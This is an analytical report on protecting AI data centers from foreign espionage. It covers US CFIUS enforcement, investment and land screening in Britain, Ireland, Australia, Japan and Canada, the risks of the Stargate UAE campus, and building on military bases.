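The Government Accountability Office had already raised doubts in 2024, when it recommended that CFIUS settle how it decides on enforcement and how many staff it needs for monitoring. Later figures haven't resolved those doubts. According to A&O Shearman, monitors found breaches in 2025, but CFIUS appears to have imposed no penalties. It had imposed five in 2024. Pillsbury cautions that the absence of penalties from the report doesn't prove there were none. CFIUS doesn't publish the agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether a breach was minor, such as a late form, or serious, such as an unauthorized visitor in a server room.

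The administration complains that the agreements last too long and cost too much. Its February 2025 policy calls for replacing open-ended agreements on investments from adversary countries with "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time". That approach works for a one-time fix, such as selling a sensitive site or removing a supplier's equipment, but works poorly when an investor keeps a board seat, because the director will see new plans every quarter. Under a strict reading of the policy, a Chinese investment in an AI operator would probably have to be either resolved with a one-time fix or refused. The policy has had little visible effect on existing agreements so far. CFIUS ended 23 of them in 2025 and 25 in 2024.

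### When the owner ignores the order

Jupiter Systems, an American company, makes equipment that the military and critical infrastructure operators use to show many video feeds on a wall of screens. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter in 2020 without telling CFIUS, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). CFIUS asked for a filing in 2024. It found that a company on a US list of Chinese military companies indirectly held an interest in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors.

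On July 8, 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days. The order immediately restricted access to Jupiter's source code, computer systems and US facilities, according to Paul, Weiss (2026). CFIUS extended the deadline twice, but Suirui didn't sell. In February 2026 the Justice Department sued, the first time it had gone to court to enforce such an order.

Suirui said it was willing to sell on reasonable terms, but argued that the government hadn't properly shown it the evidence. It also pointed out that the government hadn't identified anything harmful it had done in more than five years as owner. On May 26 the court provisionally sided with the government. It ruled that companies may raise constitutional objections in such a case, but that CFIUS had given Suirui enough information to respond. It ordered a receiver, a manager who answers to the court, to take control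 until the sale is complete, according to Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026). The litigation continued after CFIUS published its annual report in August.

Nearly 11 months passed between the order and the receivership, which would be long enough for an AI operator to train and release a new model. The government can remove a defiant owner, but it can't recover anything the owner copied beforehand. A receivership would also alarm customers and lenders, so a developer should want contracts that let it buy out an investor that CFIUS rejects.

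### Three investors in the planned campus

Suppose the developer in the worked example raises money for its operating company. The company will run models for the public, and it designs an export-controlled AI chip, so it is a TID business.

Suppose a Gulf state fund offers to buy 8 percent of the operator, with no board seat, vetoes or access to technical information. CFIUS can't review this investment. The fund would still see financial reports, from which it could estimate how many chips the company buys. That reveals little, since satellite pictures already allow a similar estimate. The developer should write the limits into the contract and refuse later requests for tours of the chip halls.

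If the same fund wants one of seven board seats, it probably still won't have control, but CFIUS can review the deal. Filing would be mandatory if exporting the chip technology to the fund's country requires a license, as exporting technology for the most advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates currently does. If the company only bought its chips, filing would be voluntary, because 8 percent is well below the 25 percent threshold. The developer should still file, because a director normally sees expansion plans, security audits and reports of break-ins, and CFIUS may clear the seat on condition that the director stays out of those discussions.

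A Chinese-linked investor is harder to notice when it invests through a fund. Suppose an American-managed fund buys 40 percent of the operator, and a tenth of the fund's capital came from a Chinese-linked limited partner, an investor who supplies money but doesn't run the fund. The partner then indirectly owns 4 percent of the operator. CFIUS can't review that stake if the partner only receives returns. The partner can even sit on the fund's advisory board if the board can't control the fund's decisions and the partner gets no technical information, according to eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*.

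If the fund's manager shares the chip designs with the partner, CFIUS can review the partner's stake, and the parties must file if the partner would need an export license to receive the technology. The Justice Department separately restricts deals that would give people tied to China access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data.

The developer may never learn the partner's name unless it asks. Before signing, it should request a list of the fund's limited partners and copies of any side letters, the private agreements that give individual partners extra rights. The contract should forbid the fund's manager from passing on technical information. That clause costs almost nothing, and a foreign intelligence service would learn more from a set of floor plans than from years of watching from the LLC's parcel. The developer should also compare the list with what it knows about the LLC's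 owners. If any names match, it should tell CFIUS and the FBI, even if neither investment looks reviewable on its own.

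## Foreign investment screening outside the United States

An American company that builds or buys an AI campus abroad is itself a foreign investor there, so the host government may review its deal. The company needs to know whether the country screens purchases of data centers and whether it screens purchases of the land around them. Britain, Ireland, Australia, Japan and Canada can each review at least some data center purchases, but of the five, only Britain has a published policy that plausibly covers an ordinary field beside a civilian data center.

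| Country | What triggers review of a data center purchase | Must the buyer file? | Bare land beside a civilian data center | Power to undo a closed deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Control of, or influence over, the company or site | Only if the company serves public bodies; a wider rule is pending | Reviewable, but nobody has to file | Yes |
| Ireland | A deal of €2 million or more by a buyer from outside Europe's single market | Yes | Only if the data center needs the land to operate | Yes |
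| Australia | A stake of 10 percent or more in a "national security business" | Yes, if the data center's customers make it critical | Buyers often have to file, but officials focus on land near government sites | Yes |
| Japan | Shares in a data-processing company | Usually, before closing | Not covered | Yes for shares, no for land |
| Canada | Any investment that could harm national security | Yes for a takeover, but up to 30 days after closing | Probably not, until the buyer starts operating there | Yes |

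### Buying the data center

Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, a buyer needs approval before taking more than 25 percent of a company active in any of 17 sensitive areas. One is data infrastructure, which for now mainly covers companies that handle data for public bodies. In the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), ministers decided to extend this area to every data center that an operator runs for other companies. Several respondents wanted to exempt minor sites. The government refused because a small data center can be critical and one buyer could acquire many that each fell below the threshold.

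The wider rule still needed secondary legislation in late September, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. Even after that legislation passes, the rule may not cover a campus that an AI company runs only for itself. The separate AI category, which the government is also revising, could cover a takeover of that company.

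British officials reviewed 1,220 filings in 2025–26 and called in 4.4 percent for closer examination. Chinese buyers were involved in 30 percent of the called-in deals and American buyers in 23 percent, so an American operator can't count on an exemption as an ally. But the government issued only nine final orders that year, and only one prohibited a deal.

The European Union leaves decisions on foreign investments to its member states. Its revised screening regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, and requires all 27 to have a screening system, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026). Member states must meet its minimum requirements by January 17, 2028, but may adopt stricter rules (Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026)). The minimum covers AI and digital infrastructure, and investments that foreign companies make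 through EU subsidiaries, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026). American and Chinese buyers will therefore no longer be able to avoid review in some countries by investing through an EU subsidiary.

Ireland, which has one of Europe's largest clusters of data centers, already goes further than the EU used to require. Its 2023 screening law took effect in January 2025. Buyers from countries other than EU members, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland must file if a deal is worth at least €2 million and concerns critical infrastructure, which includes data processing and storage. Share purchases require filing only if they also take the buyer's stake past 25 or 50 percent. American and British buyers must file on the same terms as Chinese ones. Completing a deal without a required filing is a crime punishable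 by up to five years in prison.

Australia's screening of foreign investment in a data center depends on the data center's customers. A foreign investor must file before taking a stake in a "national security business", generally 10 percent or more according to MinterEllison's *Navigating FIRB rules for national security businesses*. These businesses include companies responsible for critical data storage or processing assets. According to Allens' *Expansion in scope of transactions subject to FIRB approval rules* (2021), a data center can qualify if its company knowingly handles "business critical data" for a critical infrastructure operator, such as personal information on at least 20,000 people. A campus that runs AI models for hospitals and banks could therefore qualify, while one that only trains its owner's models probably wouldn't.

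The Australian Government's *Guidance Note 8* (2023) gives the example of a data center that qualifies as a national security business because it stores classified information for intelligence agencies. It also requires a foreign company to file before starting a national security business, so building a new data center can trigger review, just as buying one can. CFIUS has no comparable general power to review new campuses.

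Japan usually requires foreign investors to file before buying shares in designated sectors, which include data processing. The threshold is 1 percent for a listed company, with exemptions for passive investors, and a single share for an unlisted one. Japan's parliament amended the law on May 29, 2026, and the changes take effect within a year of promulgation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Japan's Foreign Investment Law* (2026). The ministries that handle filings will have to consult the prime minister's office and the foreign ministry, an arrangement that Morgan Lewis' *New FDI Regulations in Japan and Interagency Oversight Akin to US CFIUS* (2026) compares to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States.

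Canada's government can review any investment by a non-Canadian that it believes may harm national security. Buyers who take control of a Canadian business can currently notify the government up to 30 days after closing, by which time they may already have copied sensitive information. According to *New critical path for critical minerals deals* (Canadian Mining Journal, 2026), a new rule expected in early 2027 will require filing before closing in certain sectors, including for minority stakes and purchases of assets. Regulations will name those sectors. The article is about critical minerals and doesn't indicate whether data centers will be included.

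### Buying the field next door

British ministers can review the purchase of land itself, and the law sets no distance limit. In its official statement on how it uses this power, *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024), the UK Government says it is mainly interested in land that is, or is near, a sensitive site, with examples including "critical national infrastructure sites". Four months later, in September 2024, it designated data centers as critical national infrastructure. Together, the statement and the designation give ministers a published basis for reviewing the purchase of a field next to a private AI campus.

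That basis has weak points. The status covers data centers as a sector, and officials may not regard every building in it as critical. Nobody has to notify the government of a land purchase, so ministers could easily miss one. Buyers may not know they are near a sensitive site, because no search would tell them, as Forsters' *Real Estate and The National Security and Investment Act 2021* points out. The US Treasury's Appendix A is much narrower, but buyers of American land can consult it.

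An example in the earlier version of the statement, the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2021), also suggests restraint in reviewing purchases. In it, an overseas drug company with no known hostile ties buys a house beside a sensitive military site. The government considers a review unlikely because the buyer seems harmless and the base has its own defenses. For a property beside a data center, officials would probably also consider who the buyer is and how well the site is protected. Poor fences or unencrypted radios at the data center might count in favor of a review, though they would be the cheaper problem to fix.

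Australia's filing rule for land is broader than Britain's. According to Dechert, foreign buyers generally have to notify the government of purchases of Australian land, subject to price thresholds that vary with the type of land and the buyer, so officials may learn of the sale of a field beside a data center campus before it happens. However, the stricter category of "national security land" covers only land that the military uses or in which an intelligence agency has a known interest. The government's *Australia's Foreign Investment Policy* (2026) lists investments near "sensitive Australian Government facilities" among those that get extra scrutiny, but a private campus isn't such a facility. The Treasurer could still consider the campus, since the law doesn't define the national interest, but the presumption is that a purchase goes ahead.

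Irish law covers land and real estate that are "crucial for the use" of critical infrastructure. That wording fits a data center's own site and perhaps the plot under its substation, but not property that is useful only for watching the data center, such as a field or building that overlooks the loading dock.

Canada's law applies to businesses and to entities with operations in the country. It therefore probably does not cover a foreign buyer who leaves a field empty, but it does cover one who opens a workshop there.

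### Japan's law on land around important facilities

Japan has the most detailed law of the five on land near sensitive sites, but it regulates how people use the land, not whether they can buy it. According to the English version at Japanese Law Translation, the 2021 act aims to stop people from using real estate around "important facilities" and on remote islands in ways that impede their functions. The facilities are military bases, coast guard stations and any civilian infrastructure the cabinet names. So far the cabinet has named nuclear sites and some airports.

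Japan's government designates monitored areas extending about a kilometer from each sensitive facility, where it can survey who owns the land and how they use it. Around the most sensitive facilities it designates special monitored areas, where the parties to a sale of 200 square meters or more must report it in advance, along with the buyer's nationality and intended use. These duties apply to Japanese buyers as well as foreigners. Since April 1, 2026, companies have had to report additional details, according to Chambers' *Introduction of Mandatory Nationality Reporting Requirements in Real Estate-Related Transactions* (2026).

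If an owner uses the land to interfere with a facility, for example by jamming its radio signals, the Japanese government can order the owner to stop, and defying the order can bring up to two years in prison. The government's basic policy says that living in a home with a view into a facility normally doesn't count as interference. Even if Japan monitored the land around data centers, the law would do little to stop a neighbor from photographing them over time or using a radio receiver that sends out no signal.

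The surveys give Japan a count of purchases near sensitive sites, which American officials lack. Foreign people and companies bought 3,498 properties near important facilities and on remote islands in fiscal 2024, and nearly half of the buyers came from China, according to South China Morning Post's *Japan tightens land law after Chinese buyers lead property rush*. Asia Business Daily reports 583 designated areas, or about six purchases per area. The count includes buildings as well as land and does not show why the buyers wanted the properties.

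Officials now want power over the purchases themselves. Financial News (2026) reports that they expect rules aimed only at foreigners to conflict with international agreements. Rules that ignore nationality would also cover Japanese buyers acting under foreign influence, unlike a ban based on domicile such as Florida's. On June 4 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party agreed to propose such nationality-blind rules for land near military bases and similar sites, according to Adnkronos' *LDP to Propose Nationality-Blind Curbs on Land Acquisition* (2026). The cabinet hasn't added data centers to the list of important facilities, but it could probably do so without a new act if it judged that disrupting them would seriously endanger lives or property.

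### Undoing a deal that has closed

All five countries can force a foreign owner out of a business, but their deadlines for doing so differ. In Britain, ministers can call in an unreported deal for review up to five years after closing, but only within six months of learning about it. The new EU regulation requires every member state to be able to review unreported deals for at least 15 months after closing (Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026)). Ireland already allows 15 months, or five years if the buyer failed to make a required filing.

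Australia's government can call in an unreported investment for review at any time while it remains foreign-owned, according to the Australian Government's *National security*. It also has a "last resort" power to order a sale after approving a deal if a new security risk emerges. This power is useful for data centers because a site that stored photos when the government approved its purchase may hold model weights a few years later.

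The Australian government plans to widen these powers. Under the proposals in the Australian Treasury's *Further streamlining and strengthening the foreign investment framework* (2026), the Treasurer could bar particular buyers from acquiring assets that a foreign owner is required to sell, much as CFIUS could object to buyers for the Wyoming cryptocurrency mine. The Treasurer could also review contracts that give control without ownership, such as loans and offtake agreements, in which a customer commits to buying a facility's output. A foreign company that rented all of a campus's computing power might fall under that rule. The government has yet to draft the legislation.

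### Two decisions about nearby land

In November 2015, Australia's Treasurer, Scott Morrison, blocked all the foreign bidders for S. Kidman & Co., a cattle company that owned more than 1 percent of the country's land. One of its ranches, Anna Creek, was partly inside the Woomera Prohibited Area, a weapons testing range in South Australia. Morrison publicly cited the size of the holdings and the security problem of access to the range. Kidman then sold Anna Creek separately to an Australian family, and the following year the government let a joint venture between an Australian mining company and a Chinese investor buy the rest. Taking the sensitive land out of a deal is also the remedy a data center operator would usually want.

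The same year, Canada ordered Beida Jade Bird, a Chinese company, to abandon its plan for a fire alarm factory in Saint-Hubert, Quebec, about two kilometers from the headquarters of the Canadian Space Agency. The government cited national security but didn't publish a detailed explanation, and press reports attributed the order to the factory's proximity to the agency. The case is the closest foreign parallel to the corn mill at Grand Forks, except that Ottawa had jurisdiction because the company was setting up a business. As in Grand Forks, nobody showed publicly that the company intended to spy.

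Both decisions protected government sites. In the best-known case about a data center, a Chinese consortium bought almost half of the British parent of Global Switch in 2016. Global Switch's Sydney data center held files for Australia's Defence Department, which decided in 2017 to move them elsewhere. The move took years longer than planned. An AI company that rents data center space should therefore negotiate the right to leave if the owner changes, and keep a plan for doing so.

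### The planned campus, moved to England

If the campus in the worked example were in England, and the same Chinese nationals bought the field half a mile away through a British company owned by their British Virgin Islands company, the developer could probably identify them in an afternoon. British companies have to name the people who control them in a free public register, and foreign companies that own land directly have to register their beneficial owners too. Trusts and false entries leave gaps, but Delaware's registry wouldn't list the owners at all.

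The developer could then report the purchase to the government. Because the six-month limit starts when ministers learn of the sale, the developer should gather all its evidence before reporting. Chinese nationality alone wouldn't be enough, since the British statement rules out judgments based only on country of origin. Ties to a hostile state would count, as would laws that oblige a buyer to help an intelligence agency. The developer should also describe what the owners could see or intercept from the field and mention any plans they have filed for it.

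Britain therefore comes closest to protecting the surroundings of a civilian data center. Its ministers could force the sale of the field even if the nearest military base were 200 miles away, a case that CFIUS generally couldn't review. But ministers haven't publicly ordered anyone to give up land because a private data center was nearby, and China's 2018 purchase of Royal Mint Court came too early to test the power, since the act reaches back only to November 2020. Representative Moolenaar's bill would go further than British law in one respect, by requiring some foreign buyers to file before acquiring land close to a qualifying data center.

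## Assessing the AI campuses in the United Arab Emirates

The screening laws in Britain, Ireland, Australia, Japan and Canada are based on the assumption that the host government wants to protect a data center from foreign spies, but in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) an assessor has to examine the host government itself first. One of the largest AI campuses planned outside the United States is being built in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE's national security adviser controls the company that leads the project.

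### What exists so far

President Trump and Emirati leaders unveiled the five-gigawatt campus in May 2025. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads a consortium with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement at the time. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster. G42 is building it, OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate it, and Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners.

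No part of the campus is publicly known to be running. The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026, and in mid-November *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (IT Business Net, 2026) still described them only as "supposed to be live this year". Power supply could slow the later phases, because the full campus might need as much as a quarter of the electricity the country currently uses (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

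The main tenant is also uncertain. OpenAI planned to take 20 percent of the capacity but had signed no lease by September, according to unnamed people quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Funds in the region are reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The Emirati state could therefore become OpenAI's landlord, customer and shareholder.

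The U.S. government has loosened its control over the chips in stages. In November 2025 it let G42 buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. By the arithmetic in the earlier worked example of a one-gigawatt campus, those chips would need 90 to 100 megawatts, about half of the first 200 megawatts.

A rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, went much further. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets certain buyers receive any number of AI chips in the UAE without a license. These buyers are Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft. The Commerce Department also intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that invests in American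 data centers.

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and to keep it they must become American companies by then or apply again. The rule doesn't define an American company, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out. G42 plans to become one, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Only changing its place of incorporation would change little, since even a Delaware LLC can have Chinese owners.

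### What the host government could reach

The Emirati state has documented control over the campus's surroundings. Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42, and the state owns a majority of both national telecom companies, which run the cables out of the country. The state also issues foreign staff's residence visas and can send police or soldiers into the buildings.

The government's interest in hacking is also documented. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, three former US intelligence and military employees accepted responsibility for hacking operations they had carried out for the UAE's benefit while working for an Emirati company, and agreed to pay about $1.7 million. The evidence involving G42 is weaker. In 2019 The New York Times, relying on unnamed officials, reported that Emirati intelligence was using a messaging app, ToTok, to track people. The app's makers denied this. Other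 press reports linked the app to G42.

There is no public case of the Emirati government taking data from an American-run data center, but it would have means that a data center's neighbors lack. Encryption protects model weights on disks and cables, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. Recent Nvidia chips can keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip package, so a thief would have to attack the package. That is difficult, but a state that controls the building could take a server to a laboratory and spend months on it.

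### Staff

Nearly nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, and most of them need a job or a sponsor to stay. An engineer who refuses a request from the security services could lose residency for themselves and their family. In 2018 an Emirati court sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student, to life in prison for spying, and the president pardoned him within days. His case did not involve data centers, but it shows how much pressure the state can put on one person.

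Nobody has published a staffing plan for Stargate UAE, so outsiders can't say how many employees will be American or who will vet the rest. An operator can reduce the espionage risk by keeping decryption keys with staff in the United States, so nobody in Abu Dhabi can hand them over.

### Chinese equipment and G42's Chinese past

Huawei supplied 5G network equipment to both Emirati carriers, according to the companies' announcements. American worries about this equipment helped stall a $23 billion arms sale that included F-35 fighters, and the UAE suspended the talks in December 2021. Staff phones would be the main exposure at the campus, as at any site near a Huawei tower.

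G42 used to work openly with Chinese companies. In 2020 it ran a trial of a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine and set up a testing laboratory with the Chinese genetics company BGI. Its investment fund held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In late 2023 G42's chief executive said the company couldn't work with both the United States and China and was phasing out Chinese hardware. A few months later the fund said it had given up its Chinese investments.

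G42's divestment of its Chinese holdings is harder to confirm than its ties to China were. Press reports in 2024 said the holdings had moved to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees. If those reports are right, he kept his own ties to China while G42, which he controls, cut its ties. A more serious allegation rests on unnamed officials and unpublished intelligence. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that American intelligence from 2022 described G42 technology reaching Huawei and then helping China's military extend the range of its missiles.

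### The port

In November 2021 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that American intelligence agencies suspected China of secretly building a military facility at Khalifa Port, where a Chinese state company runs a container terminal. A few weeks later Anwar Gargash, a senior Emirati diplomat, publicly confirmed that the UAE had stopped work at the site after the Americans raised concerns, but said it wasn't a military facility. In 2023 The Washington Post reported, based on leaked US intelligence documents, that construction had apparently resumed.

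Reuters' sources place the AI campus near Al Dhafra Air Base, which is roughly 60 kilometers from the port. By the radio horizon formula, a listener at the port would need a mast about 170 meters tall to pick up a guard's handheld radio at the campus. A Chinese post there could follow aircraft and ships but would be almost useless for spying on the data center. The port matters more because it shows that the UAE let a Chinese state company build something the UAE's main military ally considered a threat.

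### What the safeguards say, and who can read them

| Safeguard | What is public | What could reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| American companies run the data centers | Statements by officials and companies, but no contracts | The operator's access logs and its own staff |
| License terms of November 2025 for G42 | That G42 must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" | G42's reports, or an inspection |
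| Approved-buyer list of July 2026 | The full text, which has no terms on site security | Nothing in the list itself |
| Limits on Chinese customers | The rule, in force since November 19, 2026 | Billing and ownership records |
| Microsoft's agreement with G42 | Its existence and a summary, but not the text | Microsoft's own checks on G42 |

The July rule may have weakened the license terms. The government normally attaches conditions to a license, so a company that no longer needs one faces no new conditions. The older terms presumably still bind G42 for chips it bought under them. Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies have already built security programs to satisfy earlier licenses, and expects Washington to use those programs as a model for others. Core42's chief executive argues that the change will improve security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen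 AI security*). The government could still attach conditions if it renews G42's approval in April.

Approved buyers still face restrictions on who may use the chips. The November rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It probably applies to G42, because the July rule leaves such end-use controls in place. A Chinese company could try to hide behind a subsidiary or shell company, and the operator would then have to do the same tracing as the developer in the worked example, though it would have a contract and bills to start from.

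In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. According to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology in the UAE only on strict terms, including that G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London for breaking its promises. But an arbitrator couldn't retrieve a stolen model, and a contract between the two companies doesn't bind the Emirati government.

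### How anyone would notice

Missing chips are fairly easy to detect, because an inspector can count the chips on site. If 500 of G42's 35,000 chips had gone to China and dummies had replaced them, an inspector who checked 100 slots at random would have a 76 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. Checking 200 slots would raise the chance to 94 percent. The inspector would have to pick the slots, arrive without much warning and test whether each chip works.

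The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, keeps an export control officer in the UAE, according to the July rule. BIS has limited resources for this work. It laid off staff in 2025 and lost $20 million of its budget, according to the American Security Project, which wants BIS to specify the security and reporting requirements for Gulf companies. No audit of G42 is public.

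A theft of weights would be much harder to notice, because copying a file leaves nothing missing for an inspector to count. The operator would have to detect the copying as it happened, through a limit on outgoing data or an alarm on the server, and the alarms would have to be monitored by people the thief could not influence. It is safest to send the logs to the United States continuously, so that nobody in Abu Dhabi can edit them. An interruption in the logs would also be a warning.

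A secret order from the host government could defeat all of these safeguards if it reached the right employee. American staff could report such an order after leaving the country, but a local employee with a family in Abu Dhabi would take a much bigger risk by reporting it.

### Should the chips be there, and should the weights?

The case for building in the Emirates starts with their demand for advanced chips in quantities that only the United States can supply. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that Washington can use this dependence to win concessions and steer Gulf money toward American priorities. In return for the chips, the UAE has already agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to Reuters. Refusing to supply the chips might have pushed the country back toward Huawei, although Chinese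 manufacturers couldn't have supplied a campus of this size.

Critics reply that leverage is useful only if Washington uses it. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return for the July rule. Other motives may have influenced the rule, which praises the UAE's help in the war against Iran. MGX had used a digital currency from a Trump family business for a $2 billion investment, and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about the security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Washington still has some leverage because AI chips age quickly and G42 will want new ones every few years, but to use it, Washington would have to be willing to refuse them.

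Some objections go beyond the terms of the deal. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warn that the United States escaped its dependence on the region's oil and shouldn't take on a similar dependence for AI. The concern is especially strong for model weights. A government that seized the campus would get chips that lose value every year and that it couldn't replace. But a copy of the best model would be useful immediately, and the thief could pass it on to anyone, including China.

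Supporters can answer that an American company could train its most advanced models at home and run older or smaller ones in Abu Dhabi. This is a good answer if companies stick to it, but customers will want the newest model, and the Emirates aims to connect every government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models.

Speed is a weak reason to put the newest model weights in the UAE. Light in a fiber covers the roughly 11,000 kilometers between Virginia and Abu Dhabi in about 55 milliseconds. Even with a detour, a question and the start of its answer would spend perhaps a fifth of a second in transit, which hardly matters for a reply that takes several seconds to write. Laws that require data to stay in the country and the shortage of power in the United States are better reasons to build in the UAE, but neither requires the newest weights to be there.

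### The strikes of March 2026

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran responded by launching drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American troops. Iran's strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

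Much of the damage was permanent. AWS divides its UAE operation into three zones, each with its own data centers. In September it told customers it couldn't recover data stored only in one of them. The Bahrain operation was effectively offline. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from copies they could still reach, and AWS was replacing the damaged equipment but had given no completion date. In July Iran claimed it had also destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

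Stargate UAE was a declared target as well. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the campus, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The campus's location wasn't publicly known, but two people confirmed it to Reuters. The campus is near a military base that hosts American troops and that Iran attacked during the war, whereas in Wyoming a nearby base gave the US government the legal power to remove a Chinese neighbor.

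Emirati officials then began to rethink the design, according to six unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. The first phase would go ahead with more protection against air attack, and the other four gigawatts would probably be spread over several sites instead of a single 26-square-kilometer campus. Officials were considering putting halls underground and keeping the most sensitive data, such as the military's, in chambers inside mountains. The plans also included interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it reviews the details continuously.

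These changes would help against drones but make spying harder to prevent. Several sites need several sets of guards and vetted engineers, and the cables between them run through land that the operator doesn't control. Air defenses would probably bring Emirati soldiers and their radars close to the chip halls. To avoid losing data in a strike, as happened at AWS, a company keeps copies in several places, but each copy of its model weights is another one to guard. An AI company can avoid this problem by keeping its backups in the United States and resending the weights once the site is running again.

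If the developer in the worked example rented a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi instead of building on its 500 acres, it would no longer have to worry about the LLC half a mile from its fence, but its landlord would be under the national security adviser's control. It could reasonably accept this for models whose theft it could tolerate, on three conditions: its own staff hold the keys outside the country, the logs go to the United States, and it may erase the machines and leave if G42's approval lapses or the owner changes. The Virginia or Texas site would be safer for training its most advanced models, even with a Chinese neighbor, because the neighbor could only observe the site from outside the fence.

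## Building on federal and military land

The developer in the worked example could also rent land from the federal government and build its campus inside a military base. Since 2025 the Army, the Air Force and the Energy Department have all offered land for private data centers. A base usually keeps neighbors farther away than private land does, and stronger laws protect it against intruders. But the operator would still bring its own staff, suppliers and network connections.

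### What the fence adds

The main benefit of building on a military base is distance from private neighbors. Fort Bliss in Texas covers about 1.1 million acres, and the Army has selected about 1,384 of them for a data center, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*. A campus deep inside a base that size would have no private neighbor for miles. CoStar lists established security perimeters and separation from housing among the features that attract developers to bases.

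The military leases land it isn't using, which may lie along a boundary road or even outside the base's security fence. At Hill Air Force Base in Utah, a business park on leased base land has buildings outside the fence, so people can visit them without passing through a gate. A developer should find out whether its site will be inside the fence before counting on the fence for protection.

Trespassing on a private campus is usually a minor state offense, but entering a military base for a prohibited purpose, or returning after being ordered out, is a federal crime punishable by up to six months in jail. The law on photographing defense installations, which prosecutors used against Fengyun Shi in Virginia, might also apply. Many bases also restrict drones, and the military may bring down drones that threaten certain bases, while private operators may not.

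Anyone who wants to enter a base without an escort normally has to pass a check of criminal records and terrorist watchlists. The check would stop a visitor with an outstanding warrant, but probably not an engineer with a clean record whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited.

Guards and laws don't always keep intruders out, as the drone flights over Langley Air Force Base showed. In 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of a nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached the building that stores its enriched uranium. The Energy Department has since offered land at Oak Ridge for AI data centers.

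CFIUS can also review foreign purchases of land around a military base, but only if the Treasury has listed the base. Edwards Air Force Base in California is on the 100-mile list, so CFIUS could review purchases of most rural land around a campus there. The list covers military sites, and Energy Department sites don't appear to be on it.

### The planned campus on the base

Suppose the base 12 miles away is a square with ten-mile sides, and the developer's 500 acres are in the middle. The nearest private land would be about 4.5 miles from the campus, nine times as far as the LLC's parcel is now. Radio signals from the campus would be about 80 times weaker there than at the parcel now. A camera with a 10-centimeter lens could resolve details of about five centimeters instead of five millimeters, enough to count trucks but not to read license plates. The LLC's parcel would be more than 16 miles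 from the campus and of little use for watching it.

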